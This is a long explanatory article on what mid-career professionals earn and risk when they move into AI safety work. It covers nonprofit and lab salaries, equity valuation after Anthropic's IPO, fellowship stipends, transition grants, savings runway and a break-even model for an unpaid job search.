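# Pay cuts, savings and salary norms for professionals moving into AI safety

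## What AI safety employers pay, and how to measure the pay cut

AI safety is research, policy and support work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. People come to it from software engineering, law, government, universities and business. Many are mid-career, with roughly ten or more years of work behind them, usually in another field. They often expect to earn less after the move. Some will lose more than half their pay, others will lose very little, and an engineer who joins one of the big AI companies may well get a rise. The size of the cut depends on the employer and the role. It is easy to misjudge by comparing only salaries and leaving out company stock, retirement contributions and tax.

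### Who the employers are

The best-known employers are the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They employ safety researchers as well as policy, communications and operations staff. Some nonprofits do technical research, such as METR in Berkeley, California, which measures what AI models can do without human help and how well they can evade monitoring. Other nonprofits, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, work on policy. Governments have their own institutes, and the UK AI Security Institute is the most prominent. University groups hire on academic pay scales, and funders hire people to decide who gets grants.

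Investors and customers fund salaries at the labs. Most of the nonprofits depend on donations, much of them from a small number of wealthy donors. Several of the main funders grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. The largest, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. A group that depends on two or three grants has to be careful about the salaries it offers, because it may need to keep paying them after a grant ends.

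Much more philanthropic money may soon be available. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*, reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give 80% of their stake in the company to philanthropic causes, which could come to more than $100 billion. No one knows how much of that will reach AI safety groups, or how much of it they would spend on pay.

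Pay has three parts. Base salary is the fixed yearly cash. Equity is company stock, or options to buy it, which an employee usually earns over several years. Benefits include health insurance, retirement contributions and parental leave. A nonprofit has no owners and therefore no stock to offer, which affects the comparison more than any difference in base salary.

### What the postings offer

METR is a nonprofit, but it does not pay far less than the labs. Its job feed (METR, 2026) listed a base salary of $285,548 to $503,116 for a "member of technical staff", its title for researchers and research engineers. The feed also listed $285,548 to $428,581 for an engineer to run METR's cloud computing systems, a job that requires at least eight years of experience with such systems. METR was open to paying "very experienced and exceptional researchers" well above the top of the research range.

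These figures are recent, and METR used to advertise lower pay. A job board's copy of METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* listing gives a range of $250,000 to $450,000, while a later listing, for *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, gives about $286,000 to $503,000. The two jobs differ somewhat, so the difference may not all be a raise. An older METR advertisement for research engineers offered $180,000 to $420,000. From that advertisement to the Evaluation Execution listing, the bottom of the range rose by 59% and the top by 20%. The bottom matters more to newcomers, who are more likely to start near it.

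METR has also changed how it describes its pay. A general-interest notice that METR first posted in 2023 calls compensation competitive with San Francisco Bay Area technology jobs, "excluding equity". METR's *Careers* page now advertises "Base salaries competitive with top AI labs". That seems to be true. OpenAI has reportedly advertised a safety role at $295,000 to $445,000, so METR's range starts about $9,000 lower and ends about $58,000 higher. But the claim covers only base salary, which excludes equity and bonuses.

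METR also offers good benefits, including a full match of employees' retirement contributions up to 8% of salary, 21 weeks of parental leave, unlimited paid time off and help with relocation. The match can be worth nearly $23,000 a year to someone at the bottom of the salary range, though federal contribution limits start to restrict it at higher salaries. Subject to visa rules, METR pays candidates for work tests and for the roughly two-day trial that often ends its hiring process, which will matter to those still employed elsewhere.

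METR pays lab-level salaries because it competes with the labs for the same engineers and wants them in an office in one of the most expensive parts of the United States. A group that hires policy analysts in London or Washington has neither reason to pay so much, so METR's salaries are not a reliable guide to what other nonprofits pay. Government pay for similar technical work can be much lower. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute advertised technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000 depending on seniority, and a large part of that was an allowance on top of the normal civil service salary.

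METR's ranges are for people who can program and run experiments, so they are of little use to an operations manager or a communications lead, even one applying to METR. Many career changers don't have those skills and move into operations, recruiting, finance, events or communications instead. Applicants for these jobs are better off asking for the range before the first interview and disregarding the headline figures for engineers.

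### How much of lab pay is stock

Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its required filings show unusually clearly what a frontier lab spends on staff. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculated that compensation averaged $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter, a rate of almost $1.3 million a year.

Most of this appears to be stock. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026), stock-based compensation was $1.07 billion in the same quarter. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so that is roughly $200,000 per employee for the quarter, or $800,000 a year. If the $1.7 billion includes the stock, about $475,000 per employee per year is left for salaries, bonuses and benefits, which is within METR's range for technical staff. On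 these numbers, a researcher who chooses METR over Anthropic gives up a lot of stock but little or no cash.

The averages include executives and star researchers, so a typical employee probably gets less, perhaps much less. The averages also don't separate safety staff from the people who build and sell the models.

The headline figures from after the share sale are a worse guide. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) valued all outstanding employee options and stock units at the offer price of $83 a share, an average of $43.9 million per worker. The article points out that this average doesn't describe anyone's actual holdings, and the company published only totals. Employees still had to stay long enough to earn the stock units, which made up about 37% of the shares counted, and the calculation leaves out tax and the cost of exercising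 the options.

Employees' paper wealth also varies widely. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cited an outside estimate that nearly every employee was now a millionaire on paper, that up to 2,800 held more than $10 million, and that 600 early employees held more than $100 million. Fore put the last group at 400 or more. If the estimate is about right, nearly half the staff hold less than a quarter of the "average".

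The phrase "nearly every employee" does matter to career changers, though, because it must include recruiters, accountants and office managers. An operations person who chose a nonprofit over Anthropic a few years ago may have given up more, relative to salary, than a researcher who did the same.

### How to value an offer of stock

Someone joining a lab today will not gain as much from stock options as early employees did, because new options have a higher exercise price. An option is the right to buy a share at that fixed price, so it is worth exercising only if the share is worth more. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's outstanding options had an average exercise price of $2.91, so at the offer price of $83 the average gain was $80.09 per option. A new employee who received options with an exercise price of $83 on the first morning of trading would have gained nothing by exercising them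 immediately. At that day's closing price of $97.17, the early employee's gain would have been $94.26 per option and the new employee's $14.17.

Restricted stock units are simpler. The employer promises whole shares, which the employee doesn't have to buy, and delivers them as they "vest", meaning as the employee completes the required months or years of service. Vesting commonly takes four years, and people who leave in the first year often get nothing.

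For either kind, a rough yearly value is

N × (P − K) × m ÷ T

where N is the number of shares in the grant, P the current share price, K the exercise price (zero for stock units), T the number of years over which the grant vests, and m a markdown between 0 and 1 that the candidate chooses. For options this counts only the gain available today and ignores the chance of a later rise, so it is on the low side. A grant of 8,000 stock units at $100 a share over four years, with no markdown, is worth $200,000 a year.

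The markdown is where the judgement comes in. Stock in a large public company that an employee can sell on the day it vests is close to cash, and m can be near 1. Stock in a private company is another matter, since there may be no buyer. Until November even Anthropic's stock was like this: according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), there had been no public market for its ordinary Class A shares. (The company also planned a separate Class E stock for employees, which carries a few voting rights and no economic value, so it is worth asking what class a grant is in.)

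Employees can't necessarily sell all their stock as soon as their company goes public. Fore reported that Anthropic's non-founder staff could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and another 35% after the company's 2026 earnings. An employee with $1 million of stock could sell $100,000 of it straight away and $350,000 some months later, but would have to hold the other $550,000 for longer, whatever happened to the price. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed 13% lower the same day, according to the prices Cameron gave.

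A candidate who may not last in the job should discount the stock further. This applies especially to career changers, who have less evidence than most about whether they will like the work or be good at it. There is no agreed figure for m, so a candidate can run the comparison with the stock at full value, at half and at zero, and see whether the decision changes.

### A worked example

The following example is illustrative. A single professional in California earns a base salary of $220,000 and gets $80,000 a year in the stock of a public company, which she sells as it vests. She is considering three kinds of job:

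- an operations job at a nonprofit, at an assumed $120,000;
- a technical job at a nonprofit, either at $180,000, which is where METR's older range began, or at $285,500, about where its current range begins;
- a technical job at a frontier lab, at a base of $295,000, the bottom of the reported OpenAI range, plus an assumed stock grant of $200,000 a year.

Tax is 27% of the first $100,000, 42% of the next $200,000 and 48% of anything above that. This is close to what a single employee in California pays in federal, state and payroll taxes combined in 2026. The stock is taxed like salary when it vests.

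| Job | Base salary | Stock per year | Total pay | Change | After tax | Change after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current job | $220,000 | $80,000 | $300,000 | | $189,000 | |
| Nonprofit, operations | $120,000 | none | $120,000 | −60% | $84,600 | −55% |
| Nonprofit, technical, lower payer | $180,000 | none | $180,000 | −40% | $119,400 | −37% |
| Nonprofit, technical, top payer | $285,500 | none | $285,500 | −5% | $180,600 | −4% |
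| Lab, stock at full value | $295,000 | $200,000 | $495,000 | +65% | $290,400 | +54% |
| Lab, stock at half value | $295,000 | $100,000 | $395,000 | +32% | $238,400 | +26% |
| Lab, stock worth nothing | $295,000 | $0 | $295,000 | −2% | $186,100 | −2% |

The same person could take a deep pay cut, a small one or a large raise, depending on the job. Comparing only base salaries would make all the nonprofit jobs look better paid than they are. The job at the top-paying nonprofit would look like a 30% raise when it is actually a 5% cut, and the operations job would look like a 45% cut when it is actually a 60% cut.

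Tax reduces the pay cut more in dollars than in percentage terms. The operations job pays $180,000 a year less, but she would have only $104,400 less to spend after tax, or $8,700 a month. Whether she can live on what remains is a separate question.

The 5% cut is small enough that differences in benefits or state tax can reverse it or make it much larger. If the top-paying nonprofit matches 8% of her salary in retirement contributions and her current employer matches nothing, the cut becomes a rise of about 3%. If she would be moving to California from Texas, which has no state income tax, her current job leaves her about $215,000 after tax instead of $189,000, and the after-tax cut grows from 4% to 16%, not counting rent in California.

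She should also avoid counting her old stock twice. If she leaves, she forfeits whatever hasn't vested, say $240,000 over the next three years, but the table already includes that loss as $80,000 a year. She should check whether the $80,000 a year would have continued if she stayed. If it comes from a grant made before a big rise in the share price, her next grant may well be smaller, in which case her current job pays less than she thinks.

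Few people could get all of these jobs. A lawyer or programme manager who doesn't code is choosing between the operations job and a non-technical job at a lab, where the base salary would probably be lower than in the table but would still come with stock. METR's salary ranges aren't relevant to them, and they would likely take a large pay cut at a nonprofit.

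## Stipends, grants and the risks of independent research

All of those figures are for people who already have an offer. Many career changers first spend three months to a year learning the field and producing work to show employers, and they need something to live on in the meantime. They can join a fellowship that pays a stipend (a fixed living allowance), or apply for a career transition grant, which covers living costs while they retrain or look for work. They can also do AI safety research independently, living on grants or savings. Transition grants and research grants often overlap, since many people spend a transition grant doing research.

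Very few of these stipends and grants come with employment, so recipients usually get no pension contributions or parental leave, and Americans often have to buy their own health insurance. Funders often don't withhold tax either, so anyone who spends the whole stipend will have none of it left to pay the tax due the following spring.

### What fellowships pay

MATS, a research nonprofit, has put 631 people through its fellowship, which pairs each fellow with a mentor from an organisation such as Google DeepMind or Redwood Research. Its winter 2027 programme lasts 12 weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London. It pays $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel. Fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of applicants succeed.

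About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS programme and about 120, or roughly 5%, got offers, according to an analysis of application data from MATS (2026). In the same analysis, applications predicted at most a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, so one rejection is weak evidence about a person's ability.

The Anthropic Fellows Program pays much better. Anthropic offered the cohorts that started in May and July 2026 $3,850 a week (about $16,700 a month) for four months, plus some benefits that vary by country. Fellows are not Anthropic employees, but Anthropic has since hired over 35% of them full-time.

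The Astra Fellowship, at the Constellation research centre in Berkeley, lasts five months. Constellation reports in *Astra Fellowship* that the stipend is $8,400 a month and that over 80% of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety.

In policy, the Centre for the Governance of AI pays $21,000 for three months in Washington, according to its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*. The Horizon Fellowship is closer to a job, placing people in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, normally for a year, with a possible second term. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists a salary of $130,000 for fellows, who typically have at least three years' experience or a PhD. A new senior level, for people with 12 or more years' experience, pays at least $190,000. Horizon adds $17,000 in place of benefits, a rough guide to the value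 of what the other programmes leave out.

The table compares these amounts with two mid-career pre-tax incomes: a $120,000 salary, and the Californian professional's $300,000 in salary and stock from the earlier example.

| Programme | Length | Per month | Share of $120,000 a year | Share of $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks | $6,400, plus housing and meals | 64% | 26% |
| GovAI, Washington | 3 months | $7,000 | 70% | 28% |
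| MATS extension | 6–12 months | $7,680 | 77% | 31% |
| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 | 84% | 34% |
| Horizon, fellow | 12 months | $10,800 | 108% | 43% |
| Horizon, senior fellow | 12 months | $15,800 or more | 158% | 63% |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $16,700 | 167% | 67% |

The free housing that comes with the MATS stipend saves a renter a lot of money if they can give up their flat. It helps someone with a mortgage and two children in Denver much less, because they still have to pay for the house.

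Stipends stop when the fellowship ends, and none of these programmes promises a job. Job outcomes are still fairly good. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI safety or security. But these alumni got through a very selective process, and none of the figures separates experienced professionals from recent graduates, so a 45-year-old lawyer can't use them to estimate her own chances.

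### Do fellowships fail mid-career people?

*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a 2026 essay, argues that fellowships suit people at the start of their careers, who have little to give up. An established professional has to quit a job and take a large pay cut to join a three-month programme, with no guarantee of stable work afterwards. The essay argues that the field loses people it badly needs this way, especially in communications, operations and management.

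The pay cut during the fellowship is a smaller cost than the job search that may follow. Someone who earns $25,000 a month and joins MATS gives up about $56,000 before tax over three months. If they then spend six months looking for a job, they forgo another $150,000, and they may still not find one.

The essay proposes that organisers pick people by their track record and invite them to a short workshop, instead of waiting for them to apply. Those who wanted to switch would get a transition grant, partly for the money and partly to show that people in the field want them. Organisers would then match them with a cofounder or a team of advisers who know AI safety well, so that they could start something new. The workshop is modelled on Praxis. Its organisers searched a decade of competition results for the best debaters, sent them reading, and gave them two days of talks and discussions. The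 organisers are now helping interested participants with applications.

The grant is a reasonable idea, but a professional who accepts one still has to leave a job with nothing certain afterwards, and founding an organisation is riskier than joining one. The essay also doesn't give the number of debaters who have changed careers. Replies were sceptical of its claim that a week of reading and a weekend workshop could teach an experienced person enough about AI safety, though one allowed that this might be enough for an operations role. Another possibility raised in the discussion was that the sacrifice usefully filters for commitment, which is an argument about low pay in general.

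This complaint is fair about short programmes that require people to resign first, but Horizon's fellowship avoids most of the problem. Horizon planned to make most of its 2027 offers by the end of November 2026. Fellows then train remotely and part-time from January to March, on a schedule meant to fit around a job, and look for a host organisation in April and May. Nearly all of them find one, and they can stay employed until the host has agreed a start date. Over 90% of alumni have gone on to full-time policy or government roles.

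MATS has also started the MATS Residency, a longer programme of 6 to 24 months, and offers residents four to eight weeks of support in moving on afterwards. The residency will take at most 30 people a year across all tracks. Its Bridge track is for experienced academics and professionals from neighbouring fields, but it requires an existing research record, which rules out most operations managers. MATS did not state a salary or stipend in its announcement.

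### Career transition grants

BlueDot Impact, which runs free courses on AI safety, makes the grants that the essay refers to. Its Career Transition Grants range from $20,000 to $200,000. BlueDot reports awarding $5.3 million across 84 grants, an average of about $63,000, which comes to $10,500 a month over six months or $5,250 a month over a year. It usually decides in about two weeks and doesn't publish an acceptance rate.

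Recipients of BlueDot's grant must work on the transition full-time, so they can't keep even a part-time job. They must also send weekly updates and write a final report. If they get a full-time role before the money runs out, they return the rest, so they can't count on leftover money to rebuild their savings. BlueDot calls the money a fellowship grant, not a salary, and doesn't issue a W-2 or a 1099, the forms American employers and clients use to report payments. Recipients therefore have to keep their own records and may find it harder to show a landlord or mortgage lender a steady income.

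Coefficient Giving also funds career transitions, at any career stage and in any country. Its *Career development and transition funding* gives examples that would suit experienced people: three months for a management consultant to explore options and apply for jobs, six months for a former senior machine learning engineer, and a year's sabbatical for a professor. Coefficient publishes no amounts, aims to decide within six weeks, and may reduce a grant if the recipient earns other income. It also prefers people who can't find enough money elsewhere. BlueDot doesn't require applicants to lack other funding, but it asks what difference its money would make.

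Coefficient's accounts of past recipients show how these grants can work out, though Coefficient chose the stories and all of them end well. Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a computational biology start-up, got three to six months of support to study technical AI safety. He dropped his study plan when SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, offered him an internship, which led to a full-time job. He estimates that without the grant his move would have taken several months longer. Alexandra Souly left a software job at Microsoft, used her grant to take a master's degree, did an internship and then joined the UK AI Security Institute.

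In *A Plea to the Laid-off, from an ex-Googler*, Jen describes leaving a product operations job at Google and, the following year, working as a community organiser in San Francisco with Coefficient funding, with the next role still "TBD". Jen advises laid-off technology workers to add AI safety jobs to their normal job search and to look into grants and fellowships only after employers have shown some interest. That seems sensible, particularly since one person who replied said their organisation had to turn down many qualified people in a recent hiring round.

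People who can't quit or move have fewer choices:

- Horizon's Career Accelerator is the most flexible. It is virtual, takes a few hours a week for nine months, and is open to mid-career people who need to bridge 3 to 12 months. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) describes funding of up to $100,000 per participant, for such things as an unpaid policy role or a move to Washington. Applicants generally need the right to work in the United States.
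- Coefficient has paid for part-time study. One recipient, Robi Rahman, spent four months on part-time study and internships while he finished a degree.
- BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* are worth up to $20,000 and can cover time and living costs. The average is only about $3,200, enough for a small project that tests whether someone likes the work.
- MATS accepts exceptional fellows remotely, case by case. For an earlier cohort, MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* allowed 20 hours a week for "very promising applicants" with other responsibilities, on a proportionally smaller stipend.

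Astra and the GovAI fellowship are in person. Horizon's placements are full-time and in Washington, even though the training before them is not.

### Living on research grants

Some people never take a job and move from one research grant to the next. For years they could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, averaging about $42,000 and totaling just under $35 million. The fund closed in August 2026. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a departing manager explained that the managers had other work they thought more valuable, and that other funders had moved into the area. Unusual grants, including some to individuals, had also taken a lot of time and created legal risk for the charity that housed the fund.

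EA Funds has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, typical grants are $10,000 to $150,000, individuals can apply, and applications are always open. But the fund started with only about $1 million, enough for about two dozen grants of the old average size, and it particularly wants to help new organisations start. Someone who wants living costs while studying may do better with BlueDot or Coefficient. Lightcone Commons, another new scheme, pools money from several donors and also accepts applications from individuals. It expected to give away $15 million to $25 million in its first round, with further rounds about every three months.

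Gaps between grants can turn a decent monthly income into quite a poor one. A grant of $42,000 for six months pays $7,000 a month. If the next one takes three months to arrive, the researcher has averaged about $4,700 a month over the nine months. Applying well before the money runs out helps, but funders will want to see results from the first grant, and after two or three months there may not be many.

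Having several funders to apply to gives less protection than it seems to. By one estimate from early 2025, more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from the fortune that Coefficient distributes. In May 2026 Coefficient and BlueDot began to assess applications for Coefficient's transition funding jointly, at least for some weeks, so a person who applied to both may not have got two independent opinions. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Longview Philanthropy is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund. Funders sometimes run short of money, too. *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* describes how the fund's managers put on hold the weakest 40% or so of the grants that had met their standard, because they didn't know how much money they would have.

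Independent researchers in the US may also owe more tax than employees. An employee pays 7.65% of salary towards Social Security and Medicare, and the employer pays the same again, but self-employed people pay both halves. On $84,000 of self-employment income that comes to about $11,900 before income tax, compared with $6,400 for an employee on the same salary. Whether a researcher owes this self-employment tax depends on the grant. Payment for services usually counts as self-employment income, while a true fellowship grant often doesn't, although it is still subject to income tax. It is worth paying an accountant to settle this before agreeing the grant amount.

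Independent researchers also work without much supervision. A MATS or Astra fellow has a mentor who can point out in the second week that a project is a dead end, whereas someone working alone may take four months to notice. BlueDot's check-ins help, but they don't replace working next to an expert every day. Mentors can also help fellows find jobs. One Astra fellow worked with METR during the programme and joined its policy team straight afterwards. MATS found that references from AI safety organisations counted for more in its selection than any other kind. Someone who has worked alone for a year may not have one, however good their research is.

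### How much to ask for

The Long-Term Future Fund used to offer people trying out research roughly 70% of what they could earn in industry, often for about six months. Someone who could earn $300,000 would probably get a smaller share, and someone who could earn $50,000 might get the full $50,000. BlueDot and Coefficient don't publish a formula. Both ask for a simple budget, and BlueDot agrees the amount and length of funding with applicants based on their plans and needs.

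Applicants can work out how much to request by adding up their expenses and then allowing for tax. Someone who needs $6,000 a month to live on and $1,000 a month for health insurance, and who plans six months of work and two months of job hunting, needs $56,000 after tax. If income tax takes 20%, the request should be $70,000. If self-employment tax takes another 12%, it should be about $82,000. Pension contributions and computing costs are extra. The income tax rate will be higher if the grant arrives in the same calendar year as several months of a good salary, so asking the funder to pay in January instead can reduce the tax.

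Coefficient lists applying for jobs as something it will fund, and both funders know that plans change. Applicants can still easily leave the two months of job hunting out of their request, because asking for them can feel like admitting that the plan might fail.

### The FTX collapse and the Anthropic money

In February 2022 the philanthropic arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched the FTX Future Fund and said it hoped to give away at least $100 million that year. AI safety was one of the fund's main funding areas. FTX went bankrupt in November. The fund's staff resigned and announced that the fund would be unable to honour many of its grant commitments.

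Some people had already left jobs, relying on money from FTX. Even those who had been paid could lose it, because a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover what it gave away. Effective Ventures, a charity that then housed several EA projects, later returned the roughly $27 million it had received from FTX in 2022. The collapse also left more people competing for the remaining money, so other funders could be choosier. In 2026, one person recalling the episode guessed that hundreds of people might have made costly career decisions that only made sense with FTX's money.

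It came up because of Anthropic. In spring 2026, when people in the field already talked about the company's share sale as a certainty, the same person urged great caution about any hard-to-reverse career decision that depended on it. Anthropic did go public that November, as Cameron reported, so its shares now have a market price. But the founders' pledges are not legally binding, staff can sell only part of their stock at first, and the price can fall. Donors may also put money into charitable accounts and leave it there for years. In 2026 one grantmaker estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide were seriously evaluating AI safety grants, so even willing donors may be slow to find recipients.

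Much of the money may go to organisations rather than individuals. EA Funds expects a large increase in donations and argues that the field lacks organisations that can hire people and use the money. If that is right, the Anthropic money will mostly reach career changers as job openings, perhaps a year or more from now, which they can apply for while still employed.

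## How much to save, and when to leave a job

An AI safety job search can easily outlast a three-month fellowship or a six-month grant, so most people who leave work to make the switch will also need savings. How much they need depends mainly on how long the search takes, and there are no good statistics on that.

### How long a switch takes

The most detailed evidence on experienced people comes from a 2026 study that interviewed 18 professionals trying to join the field, who averaged 15 years of experience, and seven organisation leaders and talent practitioners. One professional spent eight months in an eight-stage hiring process for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the leadership and a work trial. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects post.

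Three interviewees had won transition grants or places on paid fellowships. Seven had reached a point where continuing felt unsustainable. Their reasons included money and not knowing whether they had any chance.

The sample is small, and the interviewers found most of these professionals through their earlier article about hiring in the field, which people with a bad experience may have been more likely to answer. They also didn't separate people who had already found work from people still looking. Seven out of 18 is therefore not a drop-out rate, and the eight-month figure comes from one slow search. Eight months is still a sensible length to plan for, because a household that budgets for a typical search will run out of money in a slow one.

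Individual stories vary a lot. One careers adviser, who has spoken with hundreds of people about this, thinks efficient and driven people from many backgrounds can pivot within three months. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* describes a pivot that quick, but its writer had just finished a degree and heard about the job from a friend who ran an organisation where the writer had volunteered.

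The mid-career cases are slower. A product manager in finance, with two young daughters, took 18 months to get a job as a research manager at MATS. At one point he had applied for ten things without getting an interview. In *From Comfort Zone to Frontiers of Impact* (2025), Jim, an urban planning consultant in his late fifties, describes how he started in late 2023 and became operations director at MATS in June 2025. By the end of 2024 he had spent about 740 hours on courses, conferences, applications and some 140 one-to-one conversations. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes volunteering for AI safety groups for six months while supporting herself with commercial web design. She had some promising leads but no confirmed paid work.

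None of these three gave up all their income to search. The product manager stayed in his full-time job, and Jim worked part-time. Jim's 740 hours come to about 12 hours a week, which many people can fit around a job, though it is much harder with small children. Someone who quits can finish those hours sooner, but employers won't decide any faster. Even the eight-month hiring process must have been mostly waiting, and a candidate can keep earning full pay during that time.

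### Working out the runway

Some people have to leave first, because the job is too demanding or a grant requires it. They need to know their runway, or how long savings and other income can cover living costs without a salary.

*Why even our readers should save enough to live for 6-24 months*, a 2015 article from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, recommends that most people save enough to live for at least 6 to 12 months, and suggests 12 to 24 months for more flexibility. Its example is a software engineer who wants a year to test a start-up idea. She aims for 18 months of savings because she would also need time to find an ordinary job if the idea failed, which career changers can easily forget to allow for.

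In an illustrative household that spends $8,000 a month, one partner plans to quit and the other brings home $4,000 a month. They have $36,000 in savings they can spend. After the first partner quits, they would draw $4,000 a month from savings, which would last nine months. An eight-month search would leave them with one month of savings, which they may need to get from the offer to the first payday.

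The table shows how other changes affect the result.

| Change | Savings spent per month | Runway | Left after 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4,000 | 9 months | $4,000 |
| Health insurance now costs $1,000 a month | $5,000 | 7.2 months | $4,000 short |
| The same, plus $1,500 a month of extra childcare | $6,500 | 5.5 months | $16,000 short |
| $1,500 a month less childcare | $2,500 | 14.4 months | $16,000 |
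| The other partner also loses their job | $8,000 | 4.5 months | $28,000 short |
| A stipend of $5,000 a month after tax for the first 3 months | None for 3 months, then $4,000 | 12.8 months | $19,000 |

Childcare can raise or lower the savings needed, because a parent who looks after the children at home can save money but has much less time to study and apply. The stipend in the last row is close to what MATS pays after tax, and it adds almost four months.

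If the couple want to keep three months of expenses in reserve for finding an ordinary job, they have to stop the AI safety search after six months, with $12,000 left. They would need $44,000 to search for eight months and keep the same reserve, or $55,000 if they have to buy insurance. These totals shouldn't include retirement accounts if withdrawals trigger tax and penalties, or unemployment benefit, which Americans who resign usually can't claim.

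### The lowest acceptable salary

The household can use the same budget to work out the lowest salary it can accept. Suppose it wants to save $500 a month on top of its $8,000 of spending. With $4,000 from the other partner, the new job has to bring in $4,500 a month after tax, or $54,000 a year. If tax takes a quarter, that means a salary of $72,000, or $88,000 if the employer doesn't provide health insurance. A family with the same costs and only one earner would need $136,000, even with insurance included, which is more than the $120,000 assumed earlier for an operations job at a nonprofit.

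It is best to work out the minimum a family needs before applying. After eight months of rejections almost any offer will look good, and a family that takes a job it can't afford will have to search again. The product manager's family first agreed on the minimum they needed, and he then took a substantial pay cut that kept them above it. They also decided that they needed stability, which ruled out short-term and grant-funded roles, even those that paid enough.

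Others can't afford to work in the field. Karen Maria Alston, replying to Marais, wrote that one of her career mentors was leaving the field because of family obligations and the need to earn an income. A person in that position hasn't necessarily planned badly, though whether low pay keeps out too many people like this is a separate question.

### When is an unpaid search worth it?

A runway calculation tells people how long they can search, but not whether they should. A model published in 2025 tries to answer the second question by treating an unpaid search as a bet. It uses five numbers:

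- r, the number of suitable jobs a person can apply for in a year;
- p, the chance that any one application leads to a job;
- u, the yearly gain from getting the job, meaning the change in pay plus whatever value the person puts on the extra good they would do;
- c, the yearly burn rate, which here includes income forgone as well as savings spent;
- d, the discount rate, which measures how much less a future gain counts than a present one.

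The search breaks even when p equals

p* = c × d ÷ (r × u)

The main example is a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties with six months of savings. If c is $50,000, d is one third and r is 24, each application has to produce an average yearly gain of about $690 (c × d ÷ r). If the job would be worth an extra $60,000 a year to her (an illustrative figure), p* is $690 ÷ $60,000, or about 1.2%. At that rate, 12 applications over six months would give her a 13% chance of getting a job.

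So she could fail 87% of the time and still break even, because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. At 24 applications a year, each one costs her about $2,080 in savings. At a discount rate of one third, a lasting gain of $60,000 a year is worth three times that, or $180,000, today. Paying $2,080 for a 1-in-86 chance of $180,000 is a fair bet. Most people who take this bet will lose up to $25,000, and a few will gain far more.

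The 13% is more useful than the 1.2% because it is easier to think about and doesn't depend on r. If there are half as many suitable jobs, each application has to be twice as likely to succeed, but the required chance over six months stays the same.

The real odds could be above or below what the engineer needs. A random applicant among the 670 in the interview study had a 0.15% chance, about an eighth of what she needs. But a hiring manager in the same study routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance. If one of the 20 gets the job, each has a chance of up to 5%, about four times what she needs. Jim made 51 applications over 16 months and got one job, a rate of 2%, though people whose searches succeed are more likely to write about them. The bet is good for people who would make the 20 and terrible for most of the others, and newcomers often don't know which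 group they are in.

The $50,000 also looks low for a senior engineer who would otherwise be earning a salary. The Californian professional in the earlier example would forgo $189,000 a year after tax. The savings she lives on aren't an additional cost, since they only replace the missing pay. With the other numbers unchanged, she needs a 4.4% chance per application, or 41% over six months. The operations job would cut her after-tax pay by $104,400 a year, so to gain $60,000 a year from it, she would have to value the good she did there at $164,400 a year.

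### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that every application has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier rejections. But its author acknowledges that someone whose skills don't suit the first job probably won't suit the second, so rejections should lower a person's estimate of their chances. Suppose an applicant thinks it equally likely that her chance per application is 4% or 0.2%. The average is 2.1%, well above 1.2%. After 12 rejections it falls to about 1.7%, which is still high enough to keep applying. After about 30 it drops below 1.2%, and she should stop.

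The model also assumes that people who fail can go straight back to their old job. If the engineer needs three more months without pay to find a job, the chance of success she needs over six months rises from 13% to about 18%. If that job also pays $20,000 a year less than her old one, and the gap persists, she needs a chance of about one in three. This may be the most important correction for someone in their fifties or in a shrinking profession.

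Runway doesn't appear in the formula. Each extra month repeats the same bet, so a longer runway increases the expected gain from a good search and the expected loss from a bad one, but doesn't change whether the search is good or bad. This follows only because the model ignores risk aversion and treats every dollar lost as equally painful, so a search that is worthwhile on average can still be wrong for a particular family. The household above can take the first $4,000 from savings, but in the tenth month it has to put that amount on a credit card or take it from the mortgage payment. Someone with two months' money left may also have to withdraw from a slow hiring process that was going well.

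The value of the job is harder still to estimate, because someone else would probably have done it. Suppose the engineer would take a $60,000 pay cut to do work that she values at $120,000 a year, so u is $60,000. If the next-best candidate would have done 80% as much good, the engineer adds only $24,000, and u falls to minus $36,000. The search is then a loss on average, whatever her odds of success. With 20 good candidates in a round, the next-best one could easily be that close. On this basis, the model's author concludes that mid-career people in her position do more good by donating what the search would have cost, unless they have strong evidence that they are exceptional.

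### Too many applicants?

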